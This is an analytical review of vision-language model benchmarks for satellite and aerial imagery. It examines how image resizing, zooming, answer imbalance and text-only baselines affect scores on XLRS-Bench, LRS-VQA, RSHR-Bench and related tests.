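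In GEOBench-VLM, four models scored between 17% and 21% on changes to farm ponds, and between 11% and 22% on naming crops from a series of images, with chance at 20% for both. All four were slightly worse at naming crops from several dates than from one, even though seasonal change is one of the main clues to a crop's identity. Rating damage is also hard. On xBD, a dataset of disaster images with four damage levels, Qwen3.5-9B chose the correct level 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. EO-Jev reached 65% after training on other images from the dataset.

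The newest models do far better when they can use tools. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests them as agents on questions about four decades of land change, letting them call other programs and look at images as needed. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 85% of 226 questions correctly on all three attempts. GPT-6 Luna scored 19%, less than the 24% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

These scores measure a different ability from the scores above. When a program can compute how much forest disappeared, a right answer shows that the model can plan and carry out an analysis, but not necessarily that it can see the change. The scores also depend on whether a model attempts a question at all. GPT-6 Astra declined some questions every time, and Opus 5.5 got nearly half of those right on all three attempts.

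Some benchmarks also include questions about the future. VLRS-Bench, used by Ailuro and colleagues, includes forecasting from series of images. Suppose the images show a town spreading into farmland, and the question is what the remaining fields will become. If the options are housing, a glacier, a desert and a harbour, common sense is enough to answer it. A test of forecasting would need to take its correct answers from later images, include cases in which the trend stopped or reversed, and compare models with the simple rule that trends continue. A model that can't beat this rule may be good at judging what is plausible, which is useful, but it hasn't shown that it can forecast.

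### Geographic knowledge

A model can work out where an image was taken in several ways, which require different abilities. GPT-4V identified Brown Stadium because the word "BROWN" was written across the field. For Boston City Hall, it described a Brutalist building and chose the option known for that style. For a famous site, a model may match the image to a similar picture from its training data.

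City recognition in *OmniEarth* may mostly test this kind of memory. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 96% on prominent places and 79% on major cities, but 43% on climate zones and approximate locations. A model that worked out locations from vegetation, roofs and road layouts should do well on the last task too. Recall of famous places explains the scores better, although the options in the last task may have been harder to tell apart.

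The landmark results show the same pattern. GPT-4V's accuracy was 74% for parks and reserves but only 21% for places of worship, which is about chance. Zhang and Wang suggest that images of churches cover too small an area to provide context. Churches are also very numerous, and few are well known from aerial views.

Ordinary places make a better test. Abouelhadid and colleagues asked models which country an image of a facility came from. Qwen3.5-9B got 30% right, d3-flash 44% and EO-Jev 70%. EO-Jev's training data excluded images taken near the test sites, and the test images were at least three years newer than the training images. EO-Jev can't have improved by memorising those sites during this training, so it must have learned something more general about how countries look from above.

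### Puzzles that people also solved

*BMRS* (2026) contains 122 puzzles of a type that the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard introduced in 1967. Each shows six overhead images on the left and six on the right. The images on the left share a property that those on the right lack, and the solver must put the difference into words. In an easy puzzle, the left side might show boats and the right side aircraft. In a harder one, the objects are in the upper part of the image on one side and in the lower part on the other.

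The 113 human participants, recruited from the academic community, solved 74.5% of the puzzles they attempted. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved 89.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 86.9%, a difference of three puzzles. Both beat the human average in every category. The best open model, Qwen-3-VL, solved 42.6%, and the best specialised model solved 20.5%. Another language model graded the answers and agreed with experts 93% of the time. Grading errors at that rate could reverse the order of the top two but are unlikely to explain their lead over the rest.

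The human average is below the best that people can do, since every puzzle was solved by at least one participant. Each participant spent about half an hour on up to 20 puzzles. They scored highest on puzzles about the kind of object, at 85%, and lowest on puzzles about position, at 53%. Some of the position puzzles may have been hard because people don't expect it to matter where an object is in the frame.

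BMRS may also be a weak test of Earth observation. Qwen-3-VL solved 85% of the puzzles about whether something was present, so it could evidently recognise many of the objects, but it lacked the ability to find a common rule across 12 images. An older model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, solved 13% of these puzzles but, in earlier research, none of Bongard's original line-drawing puzzles, so the overhead view was not its main problem. The success of ChatGPT and Gemini is good evidence that they can find abstract rules in satellite images, but it is little evidence of how well they can count cars or map a flood.

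### Why one average says little

*Embodied-BenchClaw* (2026) includes a test on drone images in which Gemini 3 Pro scored 71.8%. This is the mean of five scores (90%, 54%, 93%, 33% and 89%), so it doesn't show that the model did very well on three parts of the test and poorly on one. Counting and judging scale were among the hard parts for all the models.

The choice of tasks can also determine which model scores highest. Suppose model A scores 80% on recognition tasks and 40% on counting tasks, while model B scores 60% on both. In a benchmark with four recognition tasks and one counting task, A averages 72% and B averages 60%. If the builders split counting into four tasks by type of object and keep only one recognition task, A's average drops to 48%, below B's. It therefore matters that GEOBench-VLM treats vehicles and aircraft as separate counting tasks.

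The same model can score very differently on two benchmarks that cover similar abilities. In tests by Abouelhadid and colleagues, d3-flash scored 83.5% on CHOICE and 51.9% on GEOBench-VLM. Training it on Earth observation data lowered its CHOICE score by 1.5 points but raised its GEOBench-VLM score by almost 10, so whether the training appears to help depends on the benchmark.

Comparing a model's average score with the human average can also hide large differences between tasks. *AeroGround* (2026) tests 11 tasks that combine aerial and ground-level views. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 47.8%, about a third of the way from random guessing (24.6%) to the average of four people (93.3%). On one task, Gemini scored 78.9% and the people 83.3%. On another, it scored 21.0%, slightly below chance, and the people 96.7%.

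## Do very large images make a harder test?

Many benchmarks use small square tiles, often 512×512 pixels. At 0.3 m per pixel, such a tile is 154 m wide, enough for a few houses but not a runway. Full satellite scenes can be 10,000 pixels wide, and some questions need all of that width, such as which route from the harbour to the airport has the fewest junctions. *XLRS-Bench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests on tiles can't measure how well models relate distant parts of a scene, and uses full scenes instead. Two other 2025 benchmarks, LRS-VQA and RSHR-Bench, also use very large images.

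Models do badly on all three, but a low score can come from the pixels lost in resizing as well as from poor understanding.

### Three benchmarks of full scenes

XLRS-Bench has 1,400 images that average 8,500×8,500 pixels, about 276 times as many pixels as one of the small tiles. People wrote all 32,389 of its multiple-choice questions. About 56% ask for the category or colour of a single object. Others ask about land use, counts, relative positions, routes, signs of danger such as a possible landslide, or how a count changed between two dates. The benchmark also has 12,619 objects to locate with a box and 934 captions, which average 379 words in English.

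People zoomed often and answered more than 90% of a sample of the questions correctly. The highest average among the models Wang and colleagues tested in English was 39.8%. On the grounding task, the best model, GPT-4o, got 0.46% of its boxes right.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Vision-Language Model Meets Large Remote Sensing Imagery*, built LRS-VQA from 1,657 images up to 27,328 pixels long. They picked labelled objects that a short phrase such as "the top-most ship" could identify, and had GPT-4V write questions and answers from a close-up of each object. The tested model gets the full scene and must find the object on its own. The 7,333 questions have no answer options and cover eight subjects, including colour, shape, number and surroundings.

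Luo and colleagues also had a model answer draft questions at several resolutions, and dropped the question types on which more pixels didn't help. This makes LRS-VQA a better test of fine detail, but it also partly explains the rise in accuracy with resolution, which they present as proof that the benchmark works. Better evidence comes from the 3,738 questions on colour, number and position in the remote sensing part of MME-RealWorld, an older benchmark. Luo and colleagues hadn't filtered those questions, and the same model still improved with resolution.

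*A Benchmark for Ultra-High-Resolution Remote Sensing MLLMs* (Dang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes RSHR-Bench, which has 5,329 images with a long side of at least 4,000 pixels. Some come from XLRS-Bench and others from the researchers' own drone flights. The paper gives the largest size as about 300 million pixels, but it also lists a maximum of 29,200×27,620, which would be 806 million.

The benchmark has 1,932 questions, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version, and captions for 3,913 images. The questions cover nine kinds of perception, such as colour and shape, and four kinds of reasoning, such as predicting how a place will develop. A separate single-image test has 50 images with ten tasks each. People correctly answered 237 (93%) of 255 sampled questions.

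### What shrinking does to a car

Suppose a scene is 8,500 pixels wide at 0.3 m per pixel, or 2,550 m across. If software shrinks it to 1,000 pixels wide, each pixel covers 2.55 m. A 4.5 m long car shrinks from 15 by 6 pixels to 1.8 by 0.7 pixels.

The table repeats the calculation for five models, using the maximum input sizes that Luo and colleagues list.

| Model | Largest input (pixels) | Ground covered by one pixel | Length of the car |
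|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336×336 | 7.6 m | 0.6 pixels |
| GeoChat | 504×504 | 5.1 m | 0.9 pixels |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2,304×2,304 | 1.1 m | 4.1 pixels |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,333×3,333 | 0.77 m | 5.9 pixels |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5 | 4,096×4,096 | 0.62 m | 7.2 pixels |
| No shrinking | 8,500×8,500 | 0.3 m | 15 pixels |

Image size limits for commercial models are harder to establish. Dang and colleagues list GPT-4o's limit as undisclosed and Claude 3.7's as 8,000×8,000 pixels. The Claude figure is probably the largest image it accepts, since more recent Claude models process at most 4,784 patches, or only about 1,940×1,940 pixels.

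If a question is about the colour of one car, the car covers less than a pixel of the resized image that GeoChat receives. No language model could recover the colour from that, so the benchmark is measuring the effect of resizing. Resizing removes almost nothing needed to tell whether the north of the scene is forest or city, so a wrong answer to that question does count against the model. The car question may test resizing for GeoChat and understanding for Qwen2-VL, so a ranking of the two models mixes both.

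Even so, resizing doesn't explain every low score. On XLRS-Bench, LLaVA-1.5 and GeoChat both scored 22.65% on counting and 20.21% on object properties, in both English and Chinese. This would happen if both models answered every question with the same letter, in which case their scores don't measure the effect of resizing or the models' understanding.

Two evaluations of the same model suggest how much input size matters. In *GeoScope*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on MME-RealWorld with images of up to 4 million pixels. It scored 74.5% on position and 64.0% on colour, whereas other researchers had reported 56.4% and 48.1%. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their larger input. Readers who saw an 18-point gap like this in a published table would take it for the difference between a weak model and a strong one.

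### Does more resolution raise the score?

On XLRS-Bench it hardly does. Dang and colleagues gave three models its images at about 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 pixels a side.

| Model | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.5% | 42.2% | 41.5% |
| InternVL3.5 | 38.4% | 38.6% | 39.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 37.1% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| Average | 38.3% | 39.3% | 39.8% |

In the example scene, the car would be 3.5 pixels long at 2K and 14 pixels long at 8K. Four times as much detail in each direction raised the average by only 1.4 points.

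Dang and colleagues conclude that scores on XLRS-Bench depend mainly on cues that remain after the images are shrunk. This is plausible for some of the questions, such as those about signs of danger, because a bare slope above a town is still visible in a small picture. Most models in the original paper got around 70% of the danger questions right but only 20% to 38% of those on object properties, and Wang and colleagues explain that the danger questions need little local detail.

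But a flat curve could also mean that the questions need detail that the models can't use. That detail may never reach the models, because their input limits can turn a 4K file and an 8K file into nearly the same input.

Models can also fail to benefit from the detail they receive. Luo and colleagues built a system that starts with a coarse version of the scene and moves to finer tiles where the question requires them. On MME-RealWorld, it scored 41.3% when they fixed the finest level at 2,016 pixels and 39.9% when they made it continue to 8,064. On position questions alone, accuracy fell from 49.3% to 45.1%. In another experiment, discarding the 75% of image tokens least related to the question raised accuracy from 39.7% to 41.3%. The differences are small, but they suggest that irrelevant parts of a large scene can reduce accuracy more than the extra detail improves it.

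Deng and colleagues found a much larger effect in counting. They cut pieces of different sizes from aerial images and asked Qwen3-VL-8B how many cars, trucks, ships or storage tanks each contained. Overall, its counts were fairly accurate up to about five objects and then fell increasingly short, by an average of 57% when there were more than 160. When the piece was only 256 pixels wide and shown enlarged, the average error stayed within 21% for up to 160 objects. When it was 2,048 pixels wide, the model undercounted at every number of objects. Resizing can't be the cause, because these pieces were shown without shrinking.

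In RSHR-Bench's single-image test, Dang and colleagues report modest accuracy on images 4,000 to 8,000 pixels long and a marked drop on those with 100 or 200 million pixels. This doesn't necessarily contradict the flat curve, because the larger images also show different places and come with different questions, whereas the models in the XLRS-Bench experiment answered the same questions about the same scenes at three sizes. If the 50 images are spread evenly over the five size groups, each group has only ten.

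The step from images 8,000 pixels wide to images of 100 million pixels is also smaller than it sounds, because a square image of 100 million pixels is 10,000 pixels wide. If software shrinks both to a width of 2,000 pixels, a car that was 15 pixels long becomes 3.8 pixels long in the smaller image and 3 in the larger. That difference is probably too small to explain a marked drop. Harder questions might explain it, since Dang and colleagues deliberately used more of the larger images for tasks that need fine detail, such as recognising shapes. To isolate the effect of size, they would have to show the models the same 50 scenes at several resolutions.

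### What zooming reveals about the questions

Some recent models can request an enlarged crop of an image to make out small objects such as cars. If zooming helps with one type of question but not another, that suggests the first type requires fine detail.

In *GeoEyes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from DeepEyes, an earlier system that zoomed in on the image for every question in XLRS-Bench, whether or not it helped. They trained their own model on examples with no zoom, one zoom or several, then rewarded it for zooming only when useful. GeoEyes zoomed in for 68% of the questions. Both systems are based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is in the table for comparison.

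| XLRS-Bench task | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DeepEyes | GeoEyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of an object | 40.5% | 38.1% | 66.1% |
| Category of an object | 40.6% | 41.6% | 59.5% |
| Route planning | 27.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% |
| Counting in the whole scene | 33.3% | 31.7% | 38.3% |
| Counting in a region | 40.0% | 41.0% | 40.0% |
| Relative position of two objects | 36.2% | 31.4% | 32.2% |
| Land use of a region | 77.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% |
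| Land use of the whole scene | 31.0% | 33.0% | 24.0% |
| Average of all 13 tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% | 54.2% |

GeoEyes beats DeepEyes by 4.2 points, about 3.5 of which come from colour and category questions. (The paper's text mistakenly calls the category score a counting score.) Land-use scores didn't improve, as one would expect of questions that a small picture can answer. Route-planning scores improved, but they are weak evidence about detail because another specialised model does almost as well on it without the image.

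GeoEyes also had extra training on satellite images, so zooming may not account for all of its improvement. Deng and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving Qwen3-VL-8B unchanged. In XLRS-Bench, questions about an object's colour, category or movement give its location as a box in pixel coordinates. Their program, GeoScope, cuts out that part of the scene and gives the model the enlarged crop along with the full image. With this and other aids, accuracy over 3,080 questions rose from about 46% to 72%, and the enlarged crops contributed 22.8 of the 26.2 points gained.

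The second reading of the flat curve is therefore right for these questions. They need detail, which the model can use in a close-up but not in a picture of the whole scene. The first reading fits better for questions about land use and signs of danger.

GeoScope's improvement shrinks from 26.2 points to 11.2 when all 13 tasks count equally, because the many questions with boxes belong to only three tasks. *One Adapter, Every Resolution* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ScaleEarth, a model that doesn't zoom but adjusts some of its internal weights to the ground sampling distance. It reached a similar average, 59.4% against GeoScope's 60.0%.

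The success of the close-ups also weakens the case for calling these questions a test of large images. Each question gives the object's coordinates, so a few lines of code can find the right place. The model then has to name the colour of an object in a small picture, as in the older benchmarks.

Very large images make a harder test when the model has to decide where to look. GazeEarth, another zooming method, divides the image into a 4×4 grid and inspects at most two cells. Its developers reported a score of 53.5% on XLRS-Bench, but when Deng and colleagues ran the published code, the model scored 39.6%, compared with 46.7% without GazeEarth. The drop was largest on questions about the object in a given box, where looking in the wrong cell is an obvious risk.

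Counting often needs more than a close-up. *UHR-Micro* (2026) is a benchmark of 1,212 large images in which the target objects cover less than 0.01% of the area on average, and it gives partial credit for close counts. For regions marked by a box or described in words, a program called GeoScope raised Qwen3-VL-8B's counting score from 13% to 49%, mostly by showing it the region alone. For whole scenes, showing a single view barely helped. The score rose from 24% to 40% only when GeoScope divided crowded views into smaller ones and added up the counts.

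Without a program to crop the images, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21% on the regional questions and GPT-5.5 scored 10%. A model with 8 billion parameters that had such a program beat both of these much larger models by a wide margin. The larger models might gain as much from the same crops, so this result doesn't show that the small model understands satellite images better. A fair comparison would give the cropping program to all three models or to none.

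## How much of the score can be earned without the image?

GeoLLaVA-8K, a specialised model, answered 67% of the route-planning questions in XLRS-Bench correctly. When Dang and colleagues removed the images, it still got 63% right. In such a text-only test, or blind test, the model receives the questions and any answer options but no image. The visual gain is the accuracy that the image adds:

visual gain = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

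Here it is only 4 points. Guessing at random among four options would give about 25%, so most of the 63% needs another explanation.

A model may be able to score points without the image because some answers are much more common than others. FloodNet, a set of drone images taken after Hurricane Harvey, has a question about the overall condition of the scene. The answer is "non flooded" for 86% of the images, according to *The curse of language biases in remote sensing VQA* (Chappuis, Walt and colleagues, 2023).

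A question's wording can also contain hints. If it asks for the colour of the plane in a marked box, a model can guess "white", but only if it knows that most planes are white. World knowledge can also be enough without a hint, since almost any Dutch scene 2.5 km across has a road in it.

Fu and colleagues also noticed models eliminating implausible options in text-only tests. They therefore allowed several options to be correct in *OmniEarth*'s questions about invented content. A model gets full credit for selecting exactly the correct options, half for selecting only some of them, and none if it includes a wrong one. Four options allow 15 different selections, so guessing seldom earns full credit.

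These weaknesses need different remedies. For example, better distractors make wrong options harder to eliminate, but they don't help when one answer is right 86% of the time.

### Random images and question-only models

*RSVQA* (2020), which introduced a benchmark with answers from OpenStreetMap, tested a suspicion that its own model was answering from the questions by pairing each question with a random image. Accuracy fell only from 79.1% to 73.8% on the Sentinel-2 images. On the two test sets of aerial photographs, it fell from 83.2% to 73.8% and from 78.2% to 72.5%. The paper concluded that the model relied more on the question than on the image.

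Chappuis and colleagues studied this more closely with small models that pick from a fixed list of answers, and trained some versions on the questions alone. The table shows their best model's scores on the Sentinel-2 images. The last column is the score for always giving the most common answer to that type of question.

| Question type | Correct image | Random image | Trained on questions only | Most common answer |
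|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 91.0% | 73.0% | 89.6% | 75.0% |
| Comparison | 90.8% | 79.5% | 89.6% | 66.7% |
| Counting | 70.6% | 38.9% | 60.5% | 27.4% |
| Rural or urban | 90.0% | 56.0% | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| All questions | 84.9% | 65.4% | 80.7% | 57.5% |

The images added only 4.2 points overall. They made a large difference on the rural-or-urban questions, which all have the same wording and nearly balanced answers, so a model can't infer the answer from the question's text. But these questions make up just 1% of the test.

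To find out how a model could get 90% of the presence questions right without an image, Chappuis and colleagues looked up the most common answer for each kind of object, taking account of descriptions such as "small". This lookup scored 89.0% on presence and 59.6% on counting, almost the same as the question-only model. It reached only 65.4% on comparisons, so the question-only model must have learned something about pairs of objects, perhaps which of the two is usually more numerous.

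Chappuis and colleagues also edited a few images by hand, removing a patch of forest from one and adding a patch to another. All their models gave the same answer to the forest question before and after the edit.

The model did much worse with a random image than the question-only model did with none, probably because it was using the image and the wrong one misled it. For example, if the answer to a yes/no question is "yes" for 75% of images, a model that reads every image perfectly will say "yes" 75% of the time when given random images, whatever the correct answer is. It will be right in 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of cases, while always saying "yes" would score 75%.

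Training on questions alone therefore measures how well the dataset's answers can be predicted without images, while substituting random images shows how much a particular model depends on them. This model evidently used the images, even though it could have earned most of its score without them.

### Scores relative to a baseline

A visual gain of 4 points looks small, but a model that already scores 81% without images can gain 19 points at most. Chappuis and colleagues propose a relative score that allows for this:

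relative improvement = (A − B) / (1 − B)

A is the model's accuracy and B is a baseline. The result is 0 for a model that only matches the baseline and 1 for a perfect model. They suggest two baselines: the share of questions that have the most common answer, calculated separately for each question type, and the model's own accuracy with random images. For their best model:

- Most common answer: (0.849 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575) = 0.64
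- Random images: (0.849 − 0.654) / (1 − 0.654) = 0.56

They considered using the question-only model as a baseline but preferred not to train a second model. That baseline would have lowered the result to (0.849 − 0.807) / (1 − 0.807) = 0.22. The same 84.9% accuracy therefore represents either 64% or 22% of the possible improvement, depending on the baseline. The lower figure is the better estimate of what the images contributed.

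Yuan, Mou and Zhu (2023), in *Overcoming Language Bias in Remote Sensing Visual Question Answering via Adversarial Training*, propose a different measure. It is the harmonic mean of the accuracy A and the drop in accuracy when random images, with accuracy R, replace the correct ones:

F = 2A(A − R) / (2A − R)

They used it to evaluate a training method that penalises a model for giving similar answers to the full image and to a random crop. The new model's accuracy with random images was 69.8%, down from 75.6% for an earlier model, and its F was 0.217, up from 0.135. But accuracy with the correct images also fell slightly, from 83.0% to 82.3%, so the large rise in F reflects greater dependence on the images rather than more correct answers.

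The maximum F also depends on the dataset. The perfect reader in the yes/no example has A = 1 and R = 0.625, which gives an F of only 0.55. The formula from Chappuis and colleagues gives the same model a score of 1, so its scores are easier to compare between datasets.

They found unbalanced answers in other datasets too. Giving the most common answer to each type of question scores 63% on the first set of *RSVQA*'s aerial photographs and 58% on FloodNet. FloodNet has only 15 different questions, and choosing the most common answer to each raises the score to 65%.

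Part of the imbalance arises because most things are absent from most places, so "no", "0" and "0 m²" are often the right answers. Fixed question templates make such patterns easy to learn. Chappuis and colleagues judge the problem to be worse than for everyday photographs, where models with images beat question-only models by 16.7 points in one comparison.

### Large models on XLRS-Bench

A large language model can guess answers to a benchmark's questions without training on them, because its earlier training included a lot about planes, harbours and cities. Dang and colleagues gave several such models the XLRS-Bench questions without the images. They report results for five reasoning tasks and six perception tasks.

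Qwen3-8B, a language model that can't process images, averaged 51.6% on the reasoning tasks, while GPT-4o averaged 45.2% with the images. Qwen3-8B might just be better at this kind of question, so testing the same model with and without images is a fairer comparison.

| Model | Reasoning: with / without images | Visual gain | Perception: with / without images | Visual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
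| GPT-4o | 45.2% / 52.6% | −7.4 | 28.1% / 26.0% | +2.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.5% / 50.4% | −8.9 | 33.9% / 28.1% | +5.8 |
| EarthDial | 54.9% / 54.6% | +0.3 | 30.6% / 29.7% | +0.9 |
| GeoLLaVA-8K | 51.1% / 49.6% | +1.5 | 35.5% / 28.8% | +6.7 |
| VHM | 38.1% / 36.3% | +1.8 | 22.8% / 22.3% | +0.5 |

None of the five models gained more than 2 points from the images on the reasoning tasks. GPT-4o scored lower with images than without them, mainly because of route planning (35% with images, 55% without) and questions about how a count changed between two dates (20% with images, 35% without).

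The images themselves may not have caused the loss. Some of the scores with images seem to come from the original XLRS-Bench paper, so the prompts or image sizes may have differed. Judging by the percentages, each reasoning task has only 60 to 100 questions. A score on 100 questions has a margin of error of up to 10 points, so EarthDial's gain of 0.3 could actually be a small loss or a gain of several points.

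The images matter more for perception. InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL averaged between 42% and 45% with images, while no model exceeded 31% without them. The clearest case is land use in a marked region, where GPT-4o scored 66% with images and 30% without.

GPT-4o's average gain on perception is small because it did very badly on two other tasks. Even with the images, it correctly answered only 9.5% of the questions about an object's category and 11.3% of those about colour, well below chance. The gains on these tasks are hard to calculate because the text-only rows of the published table appear to list counting, category and colour in a different order from the column headings.

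Dang and colleagues attribute the high text-only scores on reasoning to prior knowledge and cues in the language. They do not report a majority-answer baseline, which would test whether unbalanced answers could also explain the scores.

On route planning, VHM scored 46% both with and without images, and GeoChat also scored exactly 46% without them. As with the identical scores of GeoChat and LLaVA-1.5 on other XLRS-Bench tasks, both models may have chosen the same letter every time. If so, Llama3-8B's text-only score of 48%, which Dang and colleagues single out for beating most models that had the images, is only two points better than always choosing that letter.

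Again without images, Qwen3-8B scored 77% on a task that Dang and colleagues call "existence and counting reasoning", but between 28% and 35% on the benchmark's other counting tasks. It therefore has no general ability to guess counts, and the answers to this one task must be unusually easy to predict. Publishing the distribution of answers would help explain why.

Text-only scores are lower on LRS-VQA, which has no answer options. GPT-4 got 19.7% overall, Qwen3-8B 16.6% and GPT-4o-mini 8.4%. GPT-4 still answered 45% of the shape questions and 31% of the colour questions correctly, but none of the counting questions.

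Dang and colleagues conclude that LRS-VQA requires the images. But they don't report scores with images alongside the text-only scores, so their results don't show how much the images improve performance. A text-only score of 20% would support their conclusion much more strongly if the same model scored 70% with images than if it scored 25%.

### Specialised models in OmniEarth's blind test

Fu and colleagues tested general and specialised models on *OmniEarth* with and without images. Some of the open general models did clearly worse without the images, while most specialised models' scores changed little. Fu and colleagues conclude that the specialised models rely heavily on text, and suggest that repeated training on similar templates taught these models to answer from the wording and the usual distribution of options.

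This is plausible, but a model that can't do a task will also have a small gap between its scores with and without the image. GeoChat identified the type of image (optical, radar, night-time or false-colour) only 29.6% of the time when it had the image. If the questions have four options, this is close to the 25% expected from guessing, and removing the image can't lower the score by much.

The results for boxes and captions are easier to interpret. The box scores below are for images with a single prominent object. The caption scores are values of CIDEr, a similarity metric, multiplied by 1,000.

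| Model | Correct boxes: with / without image | Caption score: with / without image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.8% / 1.5% | 137.8 / 76.7 |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% / 0.7% | 151.9 / 51.5 |
| EarthDial | 54.7% / 0.4% | 72.7 / 64.8 |
| VHM | 41.6% / 0.0% | 113.0 / 112.1 |
| GeoChat | 4.3% / 2.9% | 138.1 / 121.6 |

Models drew almost no correct boxes without an image. Nearly all of EarthDial's and VHM's box scores depended on the image, so the conclusion that specialised models rely on text doesn't hold for every task. Fu and colleagues cite GeoChat's 1.4-point gain from the image as an example of a low one, but GeoChat scored only 4.3% with the image, so it could not have gained more than 4.3 points.

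VHM's captions, by contrast, matched the references almost as well when the model was given no image. Its descriptions must have been general enough to resemble many of the reference texts. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that VHM's captions have little to do with the image. The metric may also partly explain the result, since it can score a vague caption as highly as an accurate one.

GPT-4o's large gain on captions may also be misleading. If it replied to text-only prompts that it couldn't see an image, its text-only score would fall and its visual gain would rise. VHM's gain would then be lower partly because it described images that didn't exist, which is a serious fault but a different one from ignoring an image it was given.

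Models sometimes score higher by making up an answer without the images. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 60.7 for describing long-term trends in a series of images and 78.4 without the images. This may be because a typical account of a growing city shares more words with the reference answer than a detailed description of what the images show.

### Filtering with text-only models

Dang and colleagues tried to make the questions in their benchmark, RSHR-Bench, hard to answer from text alone. They had Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B attempt the draft questions without images. If accuracy was high, typically above 30%, annotators used the models' explanations to revise the questions. For example, they replaced "plane" with "main object" in questions about colour. Qwen3-8B tended to answer "top-right" when asked about orientation, so the annotators could change the correct answer to "bottom-left" or choose another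 object. They stopped once accuracy was below 30% or lowering it further became impractical.

The filtering worked only in part, as the multiple-choice scores of these five models show.

| Model | Images | Perception | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 34.9% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 32.0% | 42.2% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 30.2% | 50.1% |
| Llama3-8B | No | 25.3% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 24.5% | 53.4% |

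Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model with images, beat the text-only Qwen3-8B on perception. When asked to count objects in a marked region, Qwen3-8B got 48% right without seeing the region, compared with 41% for the best model with images.

Part of the explanation is that the models with images performed poorly. GPT-5 got only 10% of the shape questions right, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it may often have failed to choose an option. Qwen3-8B's 32% is only 7 points above chance. On several perception tasks it scored close to chance, so the filter may have worked for those tasks. The filter worked less well for colour, object category and regional counting.

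On reasoning, GPT-5's 11-point lead over Qwen3-8B suggests that the images helped more, although these are again different models. The reasoning averages may contain an error. Nine of the 17 models in the published table have identical scores on two unrelated tasks, one about the relative positions of objects and one about comparing regions in several images.

Removing the answer options widened the gap on perception between models with and without images. In the open-ended version, graded by another model, Qwen3-8B scored 28.6 without images and the best model with images scored 44.0. But on predicting how a place will develop, Qwen3-8B scored 68.1 without images and GPT-5 scored 62.5 with them. Models can apparently answer many of these prediction questions with a sensible guess about urban growth.

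Another weakness of the filter is that it adapts the questions to the mistakes of two particular models. Changing an answer from "top-right" to "bottom-left" lowers the score of a model that favours "top-right" but raises the score of one that favours "bottom-left". Dang and colleagues then used the same two models to measure how much of the score could still be earned without the image. A language model not used in the filtering would be a better check, and it might score higher.

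Chance makes this worse if a builder deletes every question that a text-only model gets right. Suppose the model guesses at random on 1,000 sound questions with four options each. The builder deletes about 250 of them because of lucky guesses, and the model's score on the other 750 is zero. Another random guesser would still get about 25% of those right.

Filtering can also leave a benchmark full of unusual cases. If the builder keeps a question about a red plane and drops ten about white ones, a model can no longer succeed by assuming that planes are white. But the remaining questions are less typical of the images people usually want to analyse, so accuracy on them may underestimate how well a model would do in practice.

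Another option is to ask each question about two similar images that have different correct answers, as Chappuis and colleagues describe for VQA v2.0, a dataset of everyday photographs. A model without images that gives the same answer both times can get at most half of these right, and it scores zero if it must answer both correctly to earn a point. Satellites photograph the same places repeatedly, so there should be plenty of suitable pairs for questions about things that change, such as whether a field is flooded.

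Fu and colleagues word each question in five ways, which is also meant to prevent correct answers without the image. This is a weaker defence because a model that always picks the most common answer can pick it all five times.

### When the text-only score misleads

A model with a high text-only score may still use the image when it has one. EarthDial's average on the XLRS-Bench reasoning tasks was about 55% both with and without images. On a test of 100 questions, a model could get that result by answering the same 55 correctly each time, or with as few as 10 correct answers in common. EarthDial's scores on individual tasks show that at least some of its answers changed. With images, it scored 10 points higher on route planning and about 7 points lower on questions about changes in a count.

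VHM's results are more suspicious because it scored the same with and without images on three of the five tasks. Comparing both models' answers to each question with and without images, or testing them with random images, would show whether they use the images. A model whose answers change with the image is using it in some way, though not necessarily well.

A low text-only score can be just as misleading, because a model may refuse to guess. Dang and colleagues also ran the remote sensing questions from MME-RealWorld without images. Llama3-8B got 31.2% right, GPT-5 22.5%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 16.2% and Qwen3-8B 15.1%. GPT-4o got 2.0%, or 76 of 3,738. Guessing at random among a few options would score much higher over that many questions. Dang and colleagues don't explain the score, but GPT-4o probably declined to answer most of the questions or chose an option that meant it couldn't tell.

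If so, its score can't be used to find questions that are answerable without the image. If GPT-4o scored 40% with the images, its visual gain would be 38 points, even though it might have scored 20% or more without them by guessing. LRS-VQA may have the same problem. Without images, GPT-4o-mini got only 1.3% of the colour questions in LRS-VQA right, while the older GPT-4 got 31%.

The same doubt applies to a much more encouraging result from outside Earth observation. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about 540 general images, including charts, documents and everyday scenes. Six open models scored about 1% to 9% without the images. On the original questions, from existing benchmarks, they scored 40% to 69% with the images and 5% to 9% without, a far larger gain than on the XLRS-Bench reasoning tasks.

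Singla and colleagues conclude that the questions can't be answered from text alone. But the models scored only 1% to 9%, less than they would by guessing among a few options, so they must have been writing free answers or refusing to guess. Some of the difference from XLRS-Bench probably comes from the form of the answers.

Singla and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new questions from the images alone. All 11 models they tested scored lowest on these questions, but human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the generated answers. Writing questions from satellite images could reduce hints from old labels and templates, but the results would need equally careful checking.

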